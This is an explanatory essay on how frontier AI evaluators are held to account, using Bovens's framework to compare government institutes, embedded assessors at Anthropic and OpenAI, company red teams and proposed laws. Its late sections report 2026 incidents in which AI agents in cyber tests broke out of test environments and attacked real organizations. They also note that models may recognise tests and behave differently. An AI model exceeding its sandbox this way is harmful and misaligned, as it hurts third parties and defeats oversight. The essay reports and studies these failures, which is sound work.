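# Who holds AI safety evaluators and institutes accountable for their own judgments

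## Who judges whether frontier AI is safe, and what would it mean to hold them to account?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Before a company releases such a model, and often afterwards, specialists test whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it acts against its makers' intentions. An evaluator is any body that tests a frontier model or its developer's safety practices and reports a judgment. Companies, ministers, investors and customers act on these judgments, but few of them could repeat the tests, so they have to trust the evaluator. It therefore matters who can question the evaluator's judgment, look at its evidence, find its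 mistakes and make it answer for them.

### The evaluators

Governments run some of these bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British science department, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The institute also publishes research, and in 2026 it reported that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

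Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 among its 2026 output. In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. NIST still publishes some material,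 including an item on GLM-5.3, which came out only in August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

Organizations outside both government and the AI developers do similar work. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior, and Transluce builds tools for examining what models do. They publish their own reports, and developers quote outside findings in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Staff of all three helped Brundage and colleagues write their case for much more outside auditing. These staff members know the present arrangements firsthand, and their employers could gain from the change.

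Companies also test their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have red teams, which attack a model before release to find out how it fails and report to the colleagues deciding on the release. The public sees their results mainly in the system card. Outsiders rarely get as much access to the model as the red teams do. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless find internal testing insufficient, because developers cannot foresee every risk their systems pose and because deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

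### From a worry to a verdict

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model would let an amateur break into a company's network. Reaching a decision takes seven steps, and people use their judgment at each one. The scores in this example are invented, but most of the methods come from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing.

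Someone has to decide which risks to test for. The British institute focused on those it thought could do the most harm: chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society such as manipulation, and systems that act on their own. The American center's remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British institute might therefore closely examine a model's ability to manipulate people, while the American center might not examine it at all.

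When designing a test, evaluators cannot have the model attack a real company, so they use a stand-in, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model must find a secret item in a target computer system. They have to decide whether success there predicts success in a real attack. The prompts should resemble what an amateur would type. Evaluators need more than one exercise, because the institute found that performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task. They must also decide how thoroughly to test. The institute planned automated tests lasting a few days, a week or two of manual work if those found something, and several weeks of attacks by experts, perhaps with trials on human volunteers, for the most worrying cases. It did not know how often the automated tests would miss problems that the more thorough ones would find.

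Evaluators also need access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to demand it and relies on the companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The American center also works by agreement. CIO Dive reported deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside organizations negotiate private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work done under these contracts.

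Suppose the model captures 6 flags out of 20. That score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out its abilities, which they call elicitation. Better prompts, extra training, or software that lets the model use tools and try again might raise it to 11. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a well-motivated attacker would. The score can also be too high if evaluators tune the model on the tasks they later use to grade it. Even an accurate score means little without a comparison. Six flags are alarming if amateurs working alone capture none, but much less so if they capture eight. The amateurs' score also depends on how long they had, whether they could search the internet, and whether they had any reason to try hard.

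Somebody has to set a threshold, the result at which a model counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 10, this model passes the quick test with a result of 6 but fails the thorough one. The British institute said it hoped to define in advance which results would cross the threshold, but was not yet doing so. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves this decision for cyber capabilities to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). After consulting others, the director determines through a classified testing process which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

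Publication is a separate decision, and an evaluator can publish everything, a summary or nothing. Evaluators have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but those reasons apply less obviously to the rules of testing. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

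Last, the developer uses the report to decide whether to release the model, delay it or repair it. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American government tests that found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. The evaluator usually has no say in the final decision. When a release goes badly, the company can point to the favorable report, and the evaluator can point to the company's decision to go ahead.

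### What it means to hold an evaluator to account

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it narrowly so that one can check whether it exists. In his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

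Here the actor is the evaluator, and the forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court, a regulator or a board. Suppose the model with 6 flags goes on sale and an amateur uses it to shut down a hospital. A committee summons the head of the institute that passed it, who must explain why the testers stopped when they did. Members ask how the score changed as the testers put in more effort, conclude that the testing was too shallow, and press the minister to replace the head.

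Scholars disagree over whether punishment belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but not that they be imposed, because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, may expose waste that only parliament can stop. The obligation to give an account can also be informal or self-imposed, so a nonprofit evaluator could submit to outside review without a law requiring it. Accountability also differs from control. A developer that narrows a test by contract partly controls the evaluator but does not hold it to account, because nobody has to justify anything.

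Bovens distinguishes at least five sorts of forum: political (elected representatives, voters, the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers who enforce a code) and social (interest groups and the wider public). He had doubts about the social sort because these groups often cannot pass judgment or impose consequences. The same doubts apply to much of the criticism that AI evaluators receive from researchers online, which evaluators are free to ignore even if it is correct.

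Identifying the actor can be just as hard. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. In an AI evaluation, one person may pick the risk, another write the tasks, engineers supply the model, and an official cut the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in 2025 for which Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. If the result had been wrong, a forum would have had to work out who made the mistake, or hold the institutes responsible as organizations and leave superiors to hold the individuals to account.

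Independence is different from accountability. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and other resources. They also say the evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests and sustain its work over time. A research group funded by a long foundation grant could meet all these conditions without having to explain its mistakes to anyone.

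Transparency is not enough either. Bovens treats it as a precondition for accountability, since a forum needs information, but publishing does not oblige any particular body to examine the information or the evaluator to reply. A group that posts every prompt and score online is still fully transparent if it deletes a reader's message pointing out a grading error.

The NSA, which has deep expertise in hacking, is the clearest example of competence without accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch errors takes part. The director answers to the president and Congress, but neither is well placed to check a classified cyber score, and the order gives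 developers no right to challenge one in court.

More accountability can also mean less independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials of the American center to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. By Bovens's definition, this reporting would be a form of accountability, though a private one, if White House officials ask the center to defend work it has finished, but it would be control if they tell the center what to find.

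### What can go wrong, and what depends on it

Evaluators face four dangers. The most obvious is a wrong judgment, in which a dangerous system passes or a safe one fails. The testing itself can also go wrong. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the British AI Security Institute describes how AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people.

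Capture is a persistent bias in an evaluator's judgments toward the interests of those it judges, takes money from or works for. It can happen without bribery, because an evaluator that hopes for access to a company's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Secrecy keeps evidence from people who could check it, so it hides mistakes even when it is justified. Concentrated discretion means that a few people choose what to test, how to interpret the results, what standard to apply and what to publish, so nobody else can correct what they overlook.

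How much harm a wrong judgment does depends on who relies on it. The AI Security Institute wrote in its account of early lessons that the science is too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A report that doesn't certify safety is advice, which readers can weigh against other evidence. But decisions have begun to depend on such reports. NIST lists an agreement under which the American center supports AI evaluation when the federal government buys AI tools. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be used far more widely, with investors and customers relying on shared assessments instead of running their own, insurers using them to price cover, and companies citing them as evidence of reasonable care.

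Relying on a shared report saves work because people no longer check for themselves. If ten hospitals each test a model and one makes a mistake, only that hospital suffers, and the other nine may notice the fault. If all ten rely on the same report, a mistake in it affects them all, and fewer people are looking for it. A wrongly favorable audit might also help a careless developer defend itself in court, while a false alarm could keep a safe product out of public contracts. Developers also have much more reason to try to influence a finding when a favorable one is worth a lot of money.

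## Whom do AI evaluators answer to today?

Few evaluators of frontier AI, if any, answer to a forum that both meets Bovens's definition and has the evidence and skill to judge their work. British ministers can replace the head of the AI Security Institute but would struggle to tell whether the institute's scores were right. Anthropic can check METR's evidence in detail, but it is the company METR is evaluating.

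### Government institutes

The AI Security Institute is part of the science department, with no separate legal existence and no act of Parliament behind its creation. The secretary of state therefore answers for it in Parliament, and can change its remit or leadership without asking Parliament. Ministers used this freedom in February 2025, when they gave the institute its present name, directed it toward security risks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

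The House of Commons committee that scrutinises the department can call the minister and the institute's officials to give evidence. The National Audit Office can examine whether the institute spends its money well and report to the Public Accounts Committee. Parliament votes on the department's budget as a whole, so it has no separate vote on the institute's. These bodies can embarrass a minister, but their members and staff are mostly generalists. They would probably need someone else to rerun a cyber test to learn that the score was wrong.

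Members of the public can request the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers government departments. The act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information that another party supplied in confidence, and a developer's secrets could fall under any of them. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, so the decision can be reviewed outside the department. Requests are likely to work better for contracts and correspondence than for test results.

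The American center has a similarly thin legal basis. The Biden administration set it up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, following an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked when he returned to office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Besides testing models, the center was to act as the industry's main contact in government and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so one small office both judges American AI companies and speaks up for them abroad. It took its present name after Trump ordered agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order reported in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

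The center's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. Congress controls NIST's budget, and its science and commerce committees can summon the officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can both investigate. The center has a small budget and no permanent leader, so neglect may threaten it more than any of these overseers do. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to the center, with exemptions for classified material and confidential business information. Courts provide less oversight because, under the Administrative Procedure Act, they generally review an agency's final actions, and a test report that changes nobody's legal rights or duties will not usually count as one. DeepSeek, whose model the center assessed this year, would probably have no case even if the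 assessment were wrong.

Both institutes depend on agreements that OpenAI called voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A developer angered by a harsh finding could therefore refuse to let an institute test its next model. That would be a serious loss for a testing body, but the developer would need no good reason for refusing, and the institute would get no hearing.

The European Union's evaluator, the AI Office, has a firmer legal basis and is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a model that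 may pose a systemic risk, but cannot overrule the office's conclusions.

The European Parliament can question the Commission, the European Court of Auditors examines its spending, and a developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel or change it. If the AI Office wrongly fails a developer, the developer has a remedy that neither Britain nor the United States provides. Citizens can complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, but they have no comparable way to overturn a finding that wrongly clears a dangerous model.

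### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators don't report to a minister, and most of their obligations are set out in private contracts. Until this year they mostly tested models remotely, connecting to them much as a customer's software would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that remote testing misses risks arising from how developers use and supervise AI internally. It proposes embedded assessments, in which evaluators would have access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices.

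The practice is very new. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

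METR's contracts with Anthropic have changed considerably within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all of its conclusions. METR published the review on October 20, based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and called it relatively lightweight. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and they expected different terms in future.

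Anthropic's current arrangement with METR dates from October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It gave up its veto over publication but can still require narrow redactions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

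It is unclear how narrow the redactions will be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, carries a notice that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. In return, METR had the useful right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions, which it had, and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR published a similar notice with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers can learn from such notices how much they are relying on METR's word, but cannot use them to verify it.

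Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for accountability. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and Congress can question the regulator about a bank it failed to examine properly. METR can publish its findings, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no public body supervises METR's work. Anthropic has the evidence to spot METR's mistakes, but it has much more reason to complain about a false alarm than to point out that METR has been too lenient.

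Legislators sometimes hear from outside evaluators. Apollo Research's chief executive has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, according to the website that carries Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But an expert who testifies about a danger is helping a committee question others. A hearing on one of Apollo's own evaluations, with the test records in front of the committee, would be closer to what Bovens had in mind.

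### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

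Transluce has disclosed the most about its contract. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its grading. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

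Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction could matter more, because OpenAI may use its most capable model only internally for months, and during that time the public would learn nothing from Transluce about how well OpenAI had tested it. The full report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee is outside the management team but still within OpenAI's structure.

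Apollo has a team of six and four months to examine whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

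METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and the description of it supports that view.

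The agreements set off a dispute because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

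OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI employee, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

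The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the program satisfies what OpenAI promised at the White House in late September, but not what Altman had promised earlier that month. The program may still turn out to be a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

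Charnock and colleagues offer a standard for comparing these contracts. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to whatever evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and make a senior employee formally responsible for acting on the findings. Serious concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if nothing else works. Apollo's protection against redaction of unfavorable findings and Transluce's channel to the Safety and Security Committee fit these recommendations, but a six-week pilot and a rule against publishing results on internal models do not.

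Even if adopted in full, the recommendations would mostly hold the developer to account. Charnock and colleagues organize their paper around seven questions, which cover what evaluators should examine, how they should gather information, when and for how long they should work, on what terms, and how they should publish and escalate their findings. None of the questions covers who should check the evaluators' own work. If METR misread the logs of a training run, the mistake would reach the board more quickly through the escalation route, but nobody on that route is responsible for catching it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They fear that embedding will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal.

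### Company red teams

A company's red team answers to managers who can see all of its evidence, question every choice it made and fire its members. On paper this is stronger accountability than any outside evaluator faces, but the managers may also want the model released. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 29, 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the people who gave the warnings needed someone above the executives to take them to, and better scrutiny of their own work would not have helped.

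At OpenAI, the red team could answer to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee's authority rests partly on safety commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover the decisions behind the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model, and that the nonprofit must answer for them. The attorneys general have legal power over the company, but their inquiry would examine the red team only indirectly, by asking what it had told its superiors. At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and Charnock and colleagues name it as a place to take serious concerns.

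When managers and directors fail to act, a red team member may have to go outside the company. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to superiors with power to investigate. Large developers must also maintain an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Red team members fit the description well, but METR's staff at Anthropic probably don't, because they are not Anthropic's employees.

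Companies also have whistleblowing policies. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, rates OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI had given OpenAI's leadership detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice. It has asked all frontier companies to publish their policies. These protections help a tester expose a manager who hides a bad result. They could also help expose a careless red team, but only if a colleague knows the tests were careless and thinks reporting them is worth the trouble.

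### Laws on evaluators and on developers

Lawmakers have recently taken an interest in independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or designate to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, have surveyed the American laws and bills. Most of these either require developers to undergo an assessment or regulate the assessors, and few do both.

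Illinois chose to regulate developers through SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for catastrophic risk by qualified professionals, but the clause that Charnock and colleagues quote from the act calls only for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore report that a company had complied without judging whether its models were safe.

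California has mostly regulated the evaluators themselves. Under SB 813, which the legislature passed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want to act as IVOs must be designated by 2028. Lawmakers paired it with AB 1405, which gives AI auditors until 2029 to enroll in a state registry. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 does not require any developer to obtain an IVO's evaluation, so its effect will depend on whether insurers, customers or other states insist on evaluations by designated IVOs.

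Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems. It too is mainly a law on evaluators, but it gives them less discretion than California's does because the state sets the risk standards they apply. Kalkar and colleagues favor this division, since they think lawmakers should decide which systems need independent evaluation and IVOs should not choose for themselves which risks warrant intervention. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea, while an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

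At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would cover both developers and evaluators. It would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department, to verify that the developers are mitigating catastrophic risks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft since June, would also have IVOs assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, with the American center as their main licensing body. It would regulate evaluators directly and developers through the assessments.

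The draft would rely heavily on a center that already struggles with its present duties. To license evaluators well, the center would have to judge each applicant's methods, check later that the applicant still followed them, and be willing to withdraw a license even when large companies relied on the evaluator. The center would also continue to test models itself. Because it would control the IVOs' licenses, they might be slow to point out its mistakes when they disagreed with it about a model.

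Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed that frontier developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, and an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports of all of these and see that the company fixes what they find. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to laws that might follow.

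The accord is mainly about developers overseeing themselves, but it does give outside evaluators a body to answer to, the board committee. Directors could ask an evaluator to defend its methods, read its evidence without redactions and recommend a different evaluator the next year. But they owe their duties to the company. If an evaluator passed a dangerous model and the company profited from the release, the committee would have to act against the company's immediate interest to expose the error. The accord doesn't entitle anyone outside the company to hear about the error.

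### Forums, powers and gaps

The table covers current arrangements, except in its last row, where the state programs are new and the federal ones are still proposals.

| Evaluator | Forum | What the forum can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Secretary of state, parliamentary committees, National Audit Office | Change its remit or leadership, question officials, audit spending | Generalists cannot easily check a technical finding |
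| American center at NIST | Commerce secretary, Congress, federal auditors | Change its mission or leadership, cut its budget, investigate | Courts are unlikely to review a test report |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, European Parliament, Court of Justice | Direct its work, question the Commission, cancel a fine | A wrongly favorable finding is harder to challenge than a fine |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and readers of METR's reports | Anthropic can inspect evidence and require redactions; readers can criticize | No public body supervises METR's work |
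| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee and readers | OpenAI controls access and can redact; the committee hears Transluce's disputes and gets its full report | The assessors' only forum with full evidence belongs to OpenAI's own structure |
| Company red teams | Managers and, in some companies, a board committee | See all the evidence, overrule or dismiss the testers | Managers may want the release, and outsiders see little |
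| IVOs | State agencies; the Commerce Department under federal proposals | Select, designate or license them | California does not oblige developers to use them, and the federal bills are not law |

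## How do AI evaluators get things wrong, and who finds out?

Evaluators could misjudge the invented model from earlier, which captured 6 flags out of 20, in four ways. Capturing flags may be a poor guide to attacking a real company, so the test would not measure the risk. The testers may have run a good exercise badly, for instance with a broken target machine. They may have run it well but misread the score, by calling the model harmless without checking what amateurs achieve alone. Or the model may have recognized the exercise as a test and behaved differently. Developers and evaluators documented all four kinds of error in 2026, largely because two sets of cybersecurity tests went wrong that summer.

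### The summer 2026 tests

Anthropic hires outside firms to build and help run some of its cybersecurity tests. One of them, Irregular, built capture-the-flag exercises for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected, and several models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company had known about the connection.

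Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents until after a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Anthropic began checking its records two days later, went through 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

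The search also missed a case. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, that it had relied on an AI agent to search the records quickly, and that the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the transcripts in August because they were assembling material for METR, an outside organization that had agreed to investigate but had not yet reviewed anything. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

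Irregular also tests models for OpenAI, a competing developer, and the same misconfiguration had let OpenAI's models onto the internet. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular on July 29 and made it public on August 4 (OpenAI, 2026).

Irregular released *Addressing Recent Incidents* after its customers had published. The firm had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain, a mistake it attributed to human oversight. It said customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours but did not blame haste. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic had described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular's account deals mainly with one of those incidents, so the public still depends mostly on Anthropic for information about the others.

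The British AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own test environment and deliberately left internet access open to give the models the tools a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. Starting on July 25, AI agents had acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a maintainer of a public software project rejected an agent's malicious code.

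AISI published this account on August 4, a week after the discovery. It admitted that it had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI called the incident the kind of behavior it exists to uncover. That description is generous to AISI, since the exercise was meant to compare two practice networks, and the alarm came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

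The consequences were mild. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by August 31 the company had resumed them and asked every organization testing such models with reduced safeguards to commit to cutting off the internet by default, verifying this before every evaluation, confirming that the task is solvable, and monitoring the model in real time. Anthropic acknowledged that its own security drive had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Irregular disabled the faulty test and added safeguards, and its account mentions no penalty or lost contract. The AI Security Institute paused its own highest-risk cyber tests and announced on October 1 that it had resumed most testing after making improvements with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

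So the contractor answered to its client, and AISI, judging by its own accounts, decided for itself what consequence it would face. METR was to examine both cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic covered transcripts and confidential interviews with staff, and ran for eight weeks with an option to extend. No findings seem to have appeared by early December. METR can work faster than that. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, dates METR's report to August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

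### A situation nobody had tested

Anthropic's pre-release audits for dangerous behavior had not shown that Mythos 5 would act this way. The company had seen milder recklessness and described it in system cards. But it had never tested its models with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, which is roughly what the models faced at Irregular.

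The audits may have been competently run and correctly interpreted. An inspector who reran them would have got the same reassuring results. To find the problem, someone had to think of a different situation to test or come across one by chance. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain.

### The right records, wrongly read

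Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also wrong, although the transcripts it was based on were accurate. In July, the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems it attacked were simulated. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest model involved, an internal research model, had stopped when it realized its target was real.

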